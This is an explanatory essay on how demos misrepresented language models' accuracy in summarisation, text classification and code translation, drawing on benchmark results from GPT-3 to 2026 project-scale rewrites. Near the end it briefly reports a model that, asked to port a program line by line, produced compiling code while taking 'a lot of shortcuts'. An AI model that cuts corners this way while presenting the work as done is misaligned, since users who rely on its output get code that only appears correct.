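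The handbag summary shows that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. Base GPT-3 began it by calling the bag the most expensive in the world, which contradicts the article, but a reader couldn't detect the error from the wording alone. In *OpenAI API Alchemy*, Mayne similarly asked GPT-3 to rewrite about 600 words from Wikipedia on quantum computing for an eighth-grader. The result reads smoothly but includes the claim that "With classical computing we perform calculations one bit at a time", which is false, since an ordinary processor works on dozens of bits at once. The post quotes only the opening of the Wikipedia passage, so readers can't check the summary against the rest. Generating several summaries and picking the one that reads best doesn't solve the problem, because it selects for fluency.

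Stiennon and colleagues considered an inaccurate news summary a low risk, since anyone can spot the mistake by reading the article. But people often want a summary so that they don't have to read the original. Viable, a product OpenAI advertised in 2021, used GPT-3 to summarise companies' customer feedback, and a manager who relied on it would have had to read the customers' comments to find an error.

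Since then, models have improved on short texts. The AI company Vectara publicly ranks models by the hallucinations in their summaries, meaning statements that the source doesn't support. It introduced a new version of the ranking after the leading models improved on the old one. Researchers now disagree partly about what counts as an error. If an article mentions Lyon and the summary adds that the city is in France, the addition is true but isn't in the source. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators mark such sentences separately from those that are simply unfaithful.

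This choice can change whether people or models score higher. Some earlier studies found model summaries more consistent with the facts than human ones, but they checked only against the source, so any background that a human writer added counted as a hallucination. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) splits each summary into single claims and checks them against outside sources, using four methods. Human summaries scored higher than the models' by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. These scores measure whether the claims are true, not whether the summary sticks to its source. Someone who wants to know what a contract says needs a summary that sticks to the contract.

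Long documents make faithfulness harder to check. The annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* spent most of their time looking for the relevant passage, and the researchers built a tool that highlights likely ones. In a novel, the passage could be anywhere in hundreds of pages. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels, distinguishes errors such as invented events, wrong causes and wrong times. Its two annotators agreed closely on every error type the study reports, scoring from 0.82 to a perfect 1.00 on a measure that corrects for chance, so careful readers can settle most cases once they have found the evidence. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, find that errors gather towards the end of summaries of long documents.

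Technical texts are still hard to summarise faithfully, even when they are much shorter than a novel. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Annotators scored 51 of the summaries on six kinds of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the most serious problem, averaging 1.55, and the three models had broadly similar results. The sample is small, and stronger models have come out since. Summaries for patients tended to score slightly worse on unsupported claims, as the researchers had expected, because plain language requires more paraphrasing and inference. Mayne's second-grader prompt requires the same kind of rewriting, for a reader even less able than a patient to notice a mistake.

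## Classifying text

A classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list. Its output is much easier to score than a summary, because each label either matches the answer key or doesn't, so researchers could look closely at how the prompt affects accuracy. They found that the same model could score almost perfectly or no better than chance, depending on details such as the order of the examples.

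### Reading a label from token probabilities

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The prompt below uses invented film reviews in a format from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021).

```
Input: A dull plot. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Wonderful music. Sentiment: Positive
Input: I would watch it again. Sentiment:
```

The software looks up the model's probabilities for only two possible next tokens, "Positive" and "Negative". Suppose "Positive" has a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.20, with the remaining 0.50 spread over words such as "Good" and "Mixed". Dividing both by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the software records the review as positive. It would do the same if the two probabilities were 0.003 and 0.002, so the label alone doesn't show whether the model was likely to write either word.

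The names of the labels matter because the model predicts words. For tasks with two labels, Brown and colleagues used meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

### Uneven scores on SuperGLUE

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, giving it 32 worked examples for each. The table shows its percentage accuracy on six of the tasks. BERT-Large is an older and much smaller model, fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's 125,000 labelled examples.

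| Task | What the model has to decide | GPT-3, 32 examples | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
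| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Average for all eight tasks | | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large on the overall score. Its average lead was small, and although it won by a wide margin on some tasks, it did no better than chance on WiC. One WiC item pairs "Room and board" with a sentence about nailing boards across windows, and the model has to decide whether "board" means the same thing in both. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of wording the task, and none worked well.

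GPT-3's accuracy on CB is also misleading, because its F1 score was only 52.0. A label's F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the items that belong under that label and rarely applies it to others. The CB score is a simple average of the F1 for each of the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. GPT-3 therefore probably did badly on at least one of the less common labels.

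Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had trouble with tasks that involve comparing two texts, which would explain its result on WiC and perhaps its fairly low scores on RTE and CB. They found more evidence in ANLI, a set of inference questions chosen to be hard for language models. Each question has three possible labels, so guessing gets about 33%. The smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored almost exactly that, even with examples in the prompt. The full model did better in the third of ANLI's three rounds, closing almost half the gap between chance and the best system.

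COPA also involves several sentences, yet GPT-3 did very well on it. This is likely because GPT-3 had learned to predict continuations, and it can treat COPA as a choice of the more probable continuation. WiC is harder to treat this way.

### Biases towards particular labels

A low score can also come from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy varied widely from prompt to prompt, most of all in the version with 2.7 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contained a negative film review followed by a positive one, and the model classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. When the researchers swapped the two examples, accuracy dropped to 51.3%.

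They traced much of this instability to three biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, so a single example could lower accuracy by making the model repeat its label. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, the small model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The model also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Finally, it favoured labels that are common words. DBPedia has equal numbers of items for each topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

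This usually pushes the probabilities for all items in the same direction. With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" such high probabilities that the normal cut-off of 0.5 labelled many negative reviews as positive. The model could still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, since a cut-off of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for this with a method they call contextual calibration. They keep the examples in the prompt but replace the test item with something that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased classifier would give each label the same probability. With a two-example sentiment prompt, GPT-3 instead gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty one:

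corrected score = P(label | examples, test item) ÷ P(label | examples, "N/A")

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "Positive" and 0.3 to "Negative" when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real review. The corrected scores for the review are 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.857 for "Positive" and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.333 for "Negative". Dividing both by their sum gives 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability the model gave it for "N/A".

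The method requires no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. The researchers averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs, though strings of random letters also worked well. The table shows the effect on the full GPT-3 with four examples in the prompt. The accuracies are averages over five random sets of examples, and the figures after ± are the standard deviations across those sets.

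| Dataset | Task | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Four news topics | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| TREC | Six types of question | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| CB | Support, contradiction or neither | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |

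Calibration took GPT-3 from mediocre to good on AG News without changing its weights or examples, but made little difference on RTE. If GPT-3's low scores on inference tasks were due only to a bias towards one label, calibration should have raised them a lot. The RTE result therefore gives some support to Brown and colleagues' explanation that comparing texts was hard for the model. The CB result is less clear, since calibration raised accuracy considerably, but only to about 61%.

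*Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) later improved on Zhao and colleagues' method. In its tests with four examples in the prompt, BLOOM, an openly available model, had an average score of 71.7 without calibration, 75.9 with the earlier method and 78.5 with the newer one.

### The order of the examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with four film reviews as examples, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, while others gave close to 50%, which is chance, even though the examples were the same.

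They found no rule for choosing a good order of examples. An order that gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the full model had a correlation of only 0.05, so finding a good order on the smaller model would have been almost useless for the larger one. Adding examples raised accuracy in tests on GPT-2, but accuracy still varied a lot with their order.

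The full GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews than the 2.7-billion-parameter version, with an average accuracy of 93.9% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, against 78.0% and 10.7 points. It was less steady at judging whether sentences were subjective or objective, where its accuracy averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Because of the cost, Lu and colleagues tested the full model on only two sets of examples with 12 orders each, so its figures are less certain.

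Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every item the same label. Calibration raised average accuracy, but the results still varied widely with the order. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to avoid bad orders without using more labelled data. They had the model generate new, unlabelled texts in the style of the examples, classified those texts with each candidate order, and preferred orders that produced a balanced mix of labels. To measure the balance they used entropy:

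H = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

Here p(label) is the share of the generated texts that received the label. H is zero if every text gets the same label, and highest if all labels are equally common. For the largest GPT-2, keeping the four highest-scoring orders raised average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%.

 The method has an obvious limit: if most real items belong under one label, a balanced mix is the wrong target.

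### Choosing a prompt without extra labels

If wording and order matter this much, someone has to choose them, and the choice usually relies on labelled data outside the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that this had made few-shot results look better than they were. They distinguish three settings:

- **Multi-distribution few-shot learning:** researchers have only a few examples of the task itself, but can also use labelled data from other tasks.

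- **Tuned few-shot learning:** the prompt holds a few examples, but researchers choose its wording or other settings by testing on a large labelled set.
- **True few-shot learning:** researchers make every choice using only the few examples they have.

Perez and colleagues count the GPT-3 paper among those that tuned their prompts, because Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve accuracy on validation items. Anyone with hundreds of labelled items for choosing a prompt could train a model on them instead, so Perez and colleagues think it is fair to compare such prompting only with methods that use the same total amount of labelled data.

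To measure the difference between tuned and true few-shot learning, they tested nine models on 41 kinds of factual statement, such as where a person was born, with an average of 12 candidate wordings for each. In the true few-shot setting, they had five examples. They put four in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example held out in turn. This is called cross-validation, and it is a standard way to make full use of a small dataset.

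The prompt-selection method didn't help much. The prompts it selected were, on average, 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. With the full GPT-3, it found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Sometimes it chose a prompt that was far worse than average, and in tests on the smaller models, using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. The pattern was similar on RTE, CB and WiC, even with only three or four wordings to choose from. The gap of 5 to 7 points may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers seem to have identified the best prompts using the same items they scored them on, which favours prompts that did well by chance.

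GPT-3 averaged lower on SuperGLUE's hidden test set than on its validation set. The validation scores listed by Perez and colleagues average 73.2, compared with 71.8 on the test set. On WiC, the score fell from 55.3 to 49.4. Tuning on the validation items could explain these drops, but so could ordinary variation between the two sets of items.

### Real classification jobs

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark designed around users who have a practical task and little data. It has 11 tasks that people would otherwise give to research assistants or crowd workers, such as finding unfair clauses in terms of service. Each task comes with instructions and 50 labelled examples, about as many as users of one classification tool were willing to label. There is no validation set, and the researchers kept the test labels private.

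To help GPT-3 do well, the researchers filled the prompt for each test item with the most similar of the 50 examples, and used cross-validation to decide how many to include. Crowd workers got the same instructions and examples, and five of them voted on each item. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the labels of each task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-3 with examples | GPT-3 without examples | Always the commonest label |
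|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this court statement overrule a precedent? | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.378 | 0.337 |
| Is this organisation a company, university or institute? | 0.908 | 0.769 | 0.628 | 0.271 |
| Does this tweet contain a complaint? | 0.897 | 0.821 | 0.290 | 0.391 |
| Is this sentence about a drug's adverse effect? | 0.830 | 0.686 | 0.163 | 0.446 |
| Which of 77 kinds is this bank query? | 0.607 | 0.299 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
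| Does this paper belong in a research review? | 0.468 | 0.516 | 0.027 | 0.493 |
| Average for all 11 tasks | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.292 | 0.331 |

The crowd workers beat GPT-3 on 8 of the 11 tasks. The biggest gap was on the bank queries, where the 50 examples left at least 27 of the 77 labels without one. Listing the labels also used up much of the context window. GPT-3 did better than the crowd on court statements, but a law firm would give that job to someone with legal training, so the crowd's score is a weak standard for comparison. On the research review, the crowd did worse than a program that always picks the most common label.

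Without examples, GPT-3's average was also below that of such a program. In at least two tasks, it almost certainly gave nearly every item the rarer label. When there are two labels and a classifier always picks the same one, its averaged F1 is q ÷ (1 + q), where q is the share of items that belong under that label. For adverse drug effects, always picking the most common label scores 0.446, which means that about 80.5% of the sentences have that label. Always picking the rarer one would score 0.195 ÷ 1.195 = 0.163, exactly what GPT-3 scored. The same calculation for the research review gives 0.027, which also matches GPT-3's score. This is an extreme case of the bias that Zhao and colleagues described, and the two scores are weak evidence of whether the model could tell the items apart.

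Alex and colleagues expected that beating the crowd workers would take substantial advances. Within a year, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported a score of 75.8% on RAFT, against 73.5% for the crowd workers and 62.7% for GPT-3. The method used the 50 examples to fine-tune a model instead of putting them in a prompt. Language models could therefore learn more from 50 examples than GPT-3's score suggested.

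### Newer models

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested nine newer models on five classification datasets and, for two of the models, compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four. Zhao and colleagues had also used three of the datasets, so the results allow a rough comparison with the original GPT-3. The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, when it answers without writing out its reasoning.

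| Dataset | GPT-3, four examples | GPT-3, four examples, calibrated | GPT-5.2, no examples | GPT-5.2, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
| AG News (topics) | 61.0 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| TREC (question types) | 60.2 | 69.7 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

The studies may not have used the same test items, so differences of a point or two mean little. On AG News, GPT-5.2 without examples is almost 27 points ahead of uncalibrated GPT-3, but calibrating GPT-3 to correct its label bias reduces the lead to about 2 points. On TREC, GPT-5.2 is far ahead with or without that calibration. The models score almost the same on film reviews, so a demo of sentiment classification would have looked much the same in 2020 as it does now.

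Across all five datasets, with and without written reasoning, four examples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 0.6 to 3.6 points, with the largest gains on detecting irony and sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gained more in most cases, by up to 13.6 points, but lost 3 points on TREC when answering directly. Without examples, it classified only 32% of the tweets in the sarcasm test correctly. Guessing between the two labels would get about 50%, so the model probably chose one label far too often. Four examples raised its accuracy only to 44%. These results don't show why examples help, and some experiments have found that they can help even when their labels are random.

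*Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of which examples are in the prompt from the effect of their order. It concludes that order is still important and that an order that works well everywhere is hard to find.

Longer context windows let prompts include many more examples, but adding examples doesn't always improve results. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, with up to 160 examples, on sorting software requirements into those that describe what a program should do and those that describe qualities such as security. On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models peaked at around 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and the smallest model got worse from the start.

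Tang and colleagues then compared each model, using its best number of examples, with earlier systems. Their top model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scored 0.95, one point above the best fine-tuned system. But they had found the best number of examples by testing on labelled data, so by Perez and colleagues' definition this is tuned few-shot learning. A user with only 20 labelled requirements could not have reliably found that number.

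## Translating between human languages and between programming languages

A sentence has many good translations, so a translation can't be marked simply right or wrong the way a topic label can. Brown and colleagues used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences it shares with a human translation, with a penalty if it is too short. Like ROUGE, BLEU rewards shared wording, so a good translation in different words gets a low score.

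### Human languages

The table gives GPT-3's BLEU scores for translation between English and three other languages. The last two columns give the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues knew of. The supervised systems learned from large sets of translated sentence pairs, while the unsupervised systems learned only from separate texts in each language.

| Direction | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, 64 examples | Best unsupervised | Best supervised |
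|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 39.9 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 |

With 64 examples, GPT-3 beat the unsupervised systems by 4 to 6 points when translating into English. It also beat the supervised scores when translating from French and German, although Brown and colleagues doubted that those scores were the best available. When translating from English, it trailed the unsupervised systems in all three languages, by 0.1 points for German and 14.2 for Romanian.

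GPT-3 scored 18.5 BLEU points lower translating from English into Romanian than from Romanian into English. BLEU scores for different output languages aren't strictly comparable, since some languages give a translator more ways to differ from the reference translation. But that can't explain GPT-3's gap, because the best supervised system scored almost the same in both directions.

The most likely reason GPT-3 translated better into English than out of it is that 93% of its training text, by word count, was English. Romanian presumably made up a tiny part of the remaining 7%. Translating from Romanian requires understanding Romanian but writing English, which GPT-3 had seen far more of than any other language. Brown and colleagues also suspect the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. They reused GPT-2's, which OpenAI had developed for almost entirely English text, so it probably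 split Romanian words into many small pieces. A demo of GPT-3 translating into English was therefore a poor guide to how well it translated out of English.

A single example nearly doubled GPT-3's Romanian-to-English translation score, from 19.9 to 38.6, and another 63 added less than a point. Because one sentence pair is too little to learn Romanian from, GPT-3 must already have been able to translate it, and the zero-shot prompt had failed to elicit this ability. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell later tackled this problem by rewording the translation prompts. On average, one example added 11.5 points for translation into English but only 3.7 for translation out of it, which fits the idea that examples helped most where GPT-3 already had the ability.

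### A code translation that looks right

The French sample in OpenAI's gallery began with a word in the wrong gender. A French reader would still understand the sentence, and the error would lower its BLEU score only slightly. Small errors matter more in programs, because a difference of a few characters can change what they do.

Two of the gallery's 48 entries translated code between programming languages. OpenAI described one of them, "JavaScript to Python", as converting simple JavaScript expressions. The prompt below is an example of the same kind of task, using an invented function that sorts a list of scores and returns the last one.

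```
JavaScript to Python

JavaScript:
function highest(scores) {
  scores.sort();
  return scores[scores.length - 1];
}

Python:
```

A model that translated this line by line would write:

```
def highest(scores):
    scores.sort()
    return scores[-1]
```

In Python, `scores[-1]` means the last item in the list, so each line seems to match the original. The two functions still behave differently:

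| Input | JavaScript result | Python result |
|---|---|---|
| 85, 92, 78 | 92 | 92 |
| 85, 100, 92 | 92 | 100 |
| an empty list | "undefined" | the program stops with an error |

JavaScript's `sort()` compares items as text unless the programmer gives it another rule, so it puts 100 before 85 because "1" comes before "8". Python compares numbers by value and puts 85 first. A translation into Python has to preserve the JavaScript order, even though the programmer probably wanted the Python one, because other parts of the program may depend on it.

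A reader who knows both languages could easily miss this difference in sort order, and so could a test that used only scores from 10 to 99. To reproduce JavaScript's order, the second line of the Python would have to be `scores.sort(key=str)`. That adds only seven characters, so BLEU, which measures shared wording, would give the wrong translation an almost perfect score.

Researchers had seen this problem by the time OpenAI launched its API. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) introduced TransCoder, a system that translates functions between Java, C++ and Python, and evaluated it with unit tests, which run a function on given inputs and check its output. Across the six directions, TransCoder's BLEU scores ranged from 64.6 to 97.0, far higher than any in the table for human languages. Yet in the weakest direction, only 24.7% of the translated functions gave the right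 outputs. When the system kept 25 candidate translations instead of one, the share of functions with at least one working translation rose by up to 33.7 percentage points. The model sometimes gave a wrong candidate a higher probability than a correct one, so someone had to run the candidates to find one that worked.

Running the translated code checks it only on the cases that the tests cover. According to *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020), the test programs leave out some features of the three languages, so TransCoder's accuracy on programs that use those features is unknown.

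### From a description to a web page

Many of the coding demos of July 2020 began with a description in English, which specifies much less than code does. Business Insider reported that in one demo, Sharif Shameem typed "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons" into a text box, and his tool built the page. *MIT Technology Review*, in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, mentions another of his prompts, "a button that looks like a watermelon". Shameem wanted to let people with no technical training design websites.

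Ordinary software sometimes did part of the work. In another demo that month, a plug-in for the design program Figma turned a description into an app screen. GPT-3 wrote a simple outline of the screen after seeing a few examples, and the plug-in's code then arranged the layout and fetched the photographs and icons.

The GPT-3 paper includes no coding test, so nobody could compare these demos with a score. A year later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the web is full of solutions to existing ones. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, often with sample results. The model has to write the rest, and the function must pass every test it is run on, an average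 of 7.7 per problem.

One problem is to write a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and are in positions 0 and 2. A function that summed all the odd numbers would return 13. One that summed all the numbers in even positions would return 12 and pass, but for the list 30, 13, 24, 321 it would return 54 instead of 0. Both functions would look reasonable to someone skimming the code.

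GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems. Codex, a GPT model that Chen and colleagues trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code, solved 28.8% with one attempt at each.

Many people who quote GPT-3's score of zero on HumanEval leave out that Chen and colleagues tested a version with 12 billion parameters, as *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) also notes, while the full model had 175 billion. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) tested a version from OpenAI's "Instruct" series that they believed had the full 175 billion, and put worked examples in the prompt. Their 5,000 test problems come from programming websites and average 293 words, much longer than HumanEval's. GPT-3 fully solved three of them, or 0.06%.

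GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 problems, while a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on code and fine-tuned on similar problems, solved 20. GPT-3 passed 0.55% of individual tests, against 6.16% for the small GPT-2. Some problems have only "YES" and "NO" as possible answers, and a program that always printed "YES" would pass some of their tests, so GPT-3 probably failed to produce a working program in the required form most of the time. A better prompt might have helped with that, so its score with this prompt may understate what it could do.

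Training on code made far more difference than size. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a 12-million-parameter version of Codex solved 2.0% of the HumanEval problems. GPT-J, another group's 6-billion-parameter model, trained on data that was 8% code, solved 11.6%.

### How the demos and the zero can both be true

Chen and colleagues say that GPT-3 could write simple programs from descriptions, and that this led them to build Codex. The demos are consistent with the near-zero scores because the demo tasks were much less demanding.

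Buttons and search boxes are among the most common elements of web pages, and GPT-3's training data probably included many tutorials with code for them. The descriptions were also loose, so many different pages would satisfy a request for a button that looks like a watermelon, even if the green was slightly off. A HumanEval description, by contrast, specifies the correct output for every input. To measure how longer instructions affect Codex, Chen and colleagues chained together simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase". Each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, so a model that handles one step well can easily fail at five.

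Shameem's pages appeared on screen, so the code must have run, but nobody ran it against a fixed set of tests. A person looked at the result and decided whether it was good enough to show. In HumanEval, code that needed even the minor fixes Gwern mentioned would fail.

The person could also pick the best of several outputs, and for code the effect of that choice is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. They generated n = 200 attempts for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

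pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random all fail. If 10 of the 200 attempts at a problem pass, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 41% and pass@100 is 99.9%.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt and 70.2% within 100. These figures assume that someone can tell which attempt is right, and the tests do that job. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing without tests, using a version of Codex with extra training on single functions:

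| How they chose the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 37.7% |
| Of 100 attempts, the one the model found most probable per token | 44.5% |
| Of 100 attempts, one that passed the tests | 77.5% |

Choosing programs by the model's own probabilities gave less than a fifth of the gain from testing them. BLEU wasn't much help either, since the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues show one program with mathematics that looks right for a counting problem, but it passes none of the problem's tests.

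### Translation between pairs of languages in 2023

In *Lost in Translation*, Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) had seven models translate 1,700 pieces of code between C, C++, Go, Java and Python, producing 43,379 translations. A translation counted as successful only if it compiled (could be turned into a runnable program), ran without errors and passed the tests that came with the original. GPT-4 had the highest success rate, at 47.3%, followed by StarCoder, a model trained on code, at 14.5%. The lowest rate was 2.1%.

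GPT-4's average combines very different results:

| Source of the code | Pieces of code | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeNet (small programs) | 1,000 | 82.0% |
| AVATAR (small programs) | 499 | 61.5% |
| EvalPlus (single functions) | 164 | 79.3% |
| Commons CLI (a real Java project) | 22 | 13.6% |
| Click (a real Python project) | 15 | 0.0% |

Pan and colleagues give each row equal weight, so 37 files from real projects make up two-fifths of the average. If every translation counted equally, GPT-4's rate would be about 75%. A user could expect success most of the time on a short exercise but almost never on a real project, so neither average is a good guide to either case. Even the 13.6% overstates success on real projects, because it represents three very simple files that compiled. The translated projects had so many syntax errors that the tests never ran.

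The choice of languages mattered less. GPT-4's success rate on CodeNet ranged only from 79.9% for programs originally in Python to 85.5% for those in Go. Translations into Go failed to compile more often than others because the Go compiler rejects small faults such as unused variables.

Across all seven models, 77.8% of the failed translations didn't compile and 8.4% stopped with an error. Another 13.4% ran to the end but gave the wrong answer, as the Python function for the highest score does. A user who checks only that a translation runs would accept that last group. Tests also miss some wrong translations. Translations failed more often when the code had more tests, and CodeNet had only one test per program. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same weakness in their benchmark. They read 12 programs that had passed problems with only two tests, and 8 were wrong.

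The results also depended on the prompt. The makers of CodeGeeX, another model trained on code, had tested it with prompts that included the opening lines of the correct translation. Pan and colleagues left those lines out, since a real user wouldn't have them, and the model's score on the same test fell from 25.6% to 0.02%. Giving GPT-4 the error messages from its failed attempts raised its success rate by 12%.

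### Whole projects in 2026

Models can now translate entire software projects, usually as agents that repeatedly write, run and correct code. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) describes one such system. Its translations passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests, compared with 25.7% for competing techniques. The system also translated the projects' own tests, and its code passed 98.1% of those. In one project, the code failed 57 of the independently checked tests but none of the tests the system had translated, so a pass rate can depend heavily on who prepared the tests.

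One large example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) moving it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. He discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. About 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

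Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without translation. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks, and the new version passed all of them before Sumner accepted it. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. According to Bun, most of them came from code that is "syntactically identical in both languages but semantically different".

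In one case, the original Zig code added a file to a list inside an `assert`, a check that a condition holds. Zig always runs the code inside the check. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent, but the version that users receive omits it and everything inside it. The file was therefore added to the list only in the developers' version. Another fault made the Rust program crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the last byte.

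Other companies have done similar work. Toub (2026) reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* a move to 800,000 lines of Rust now in use, and Anthropic describes an employee who moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Simple prompts can still give misleading results. The blogger vjeux asked Claude to port a Pokémon program to Rust line by line and got thousands of lines that compiled, but the model had taken "a lot of shortcuts".

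Translation from C to Rust has attracted the most research, because memory errors in C are a leading cause of security holes. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 systems that use language models for this. Eleven had released both the original C and their Rust translations in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on newly generated inputs and found wrong translations from all eleven systems. There were 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

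The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of these, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the problem. One translated function should compute n(2n − 1), but the Rust version sums a series that equals n². For n = 3, the C version returns 15 and the Rust version returns 9. According to the system's records, this function passed two checks. One was set up to try only n = 0 and n = 1, where the two formulas agree, and because of a setup mistake it never reached the comparison. Another system's check used only the test program's overall result, which was reported as success even when its tests failed.

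These results don't give an error rate for today's best models, since older models produced some of the translations in 2024. The true number of defects is probably higher than 160, because when Hassnain planted bugs, the new tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. The study also found that thorough checks worked. One system had compared the C and the Rust by running both on large numbers of generated inputs (differential fuzzing), and its log shows that this check had correctly rejected all six of the defective files that Hassnain found. The system's researchers had released those files as successes anyway.

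Google used differential fuzzing when it replaced giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, with an AI translation in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version runs as fast as the old one, but the project showed that such translations still need human oversight.

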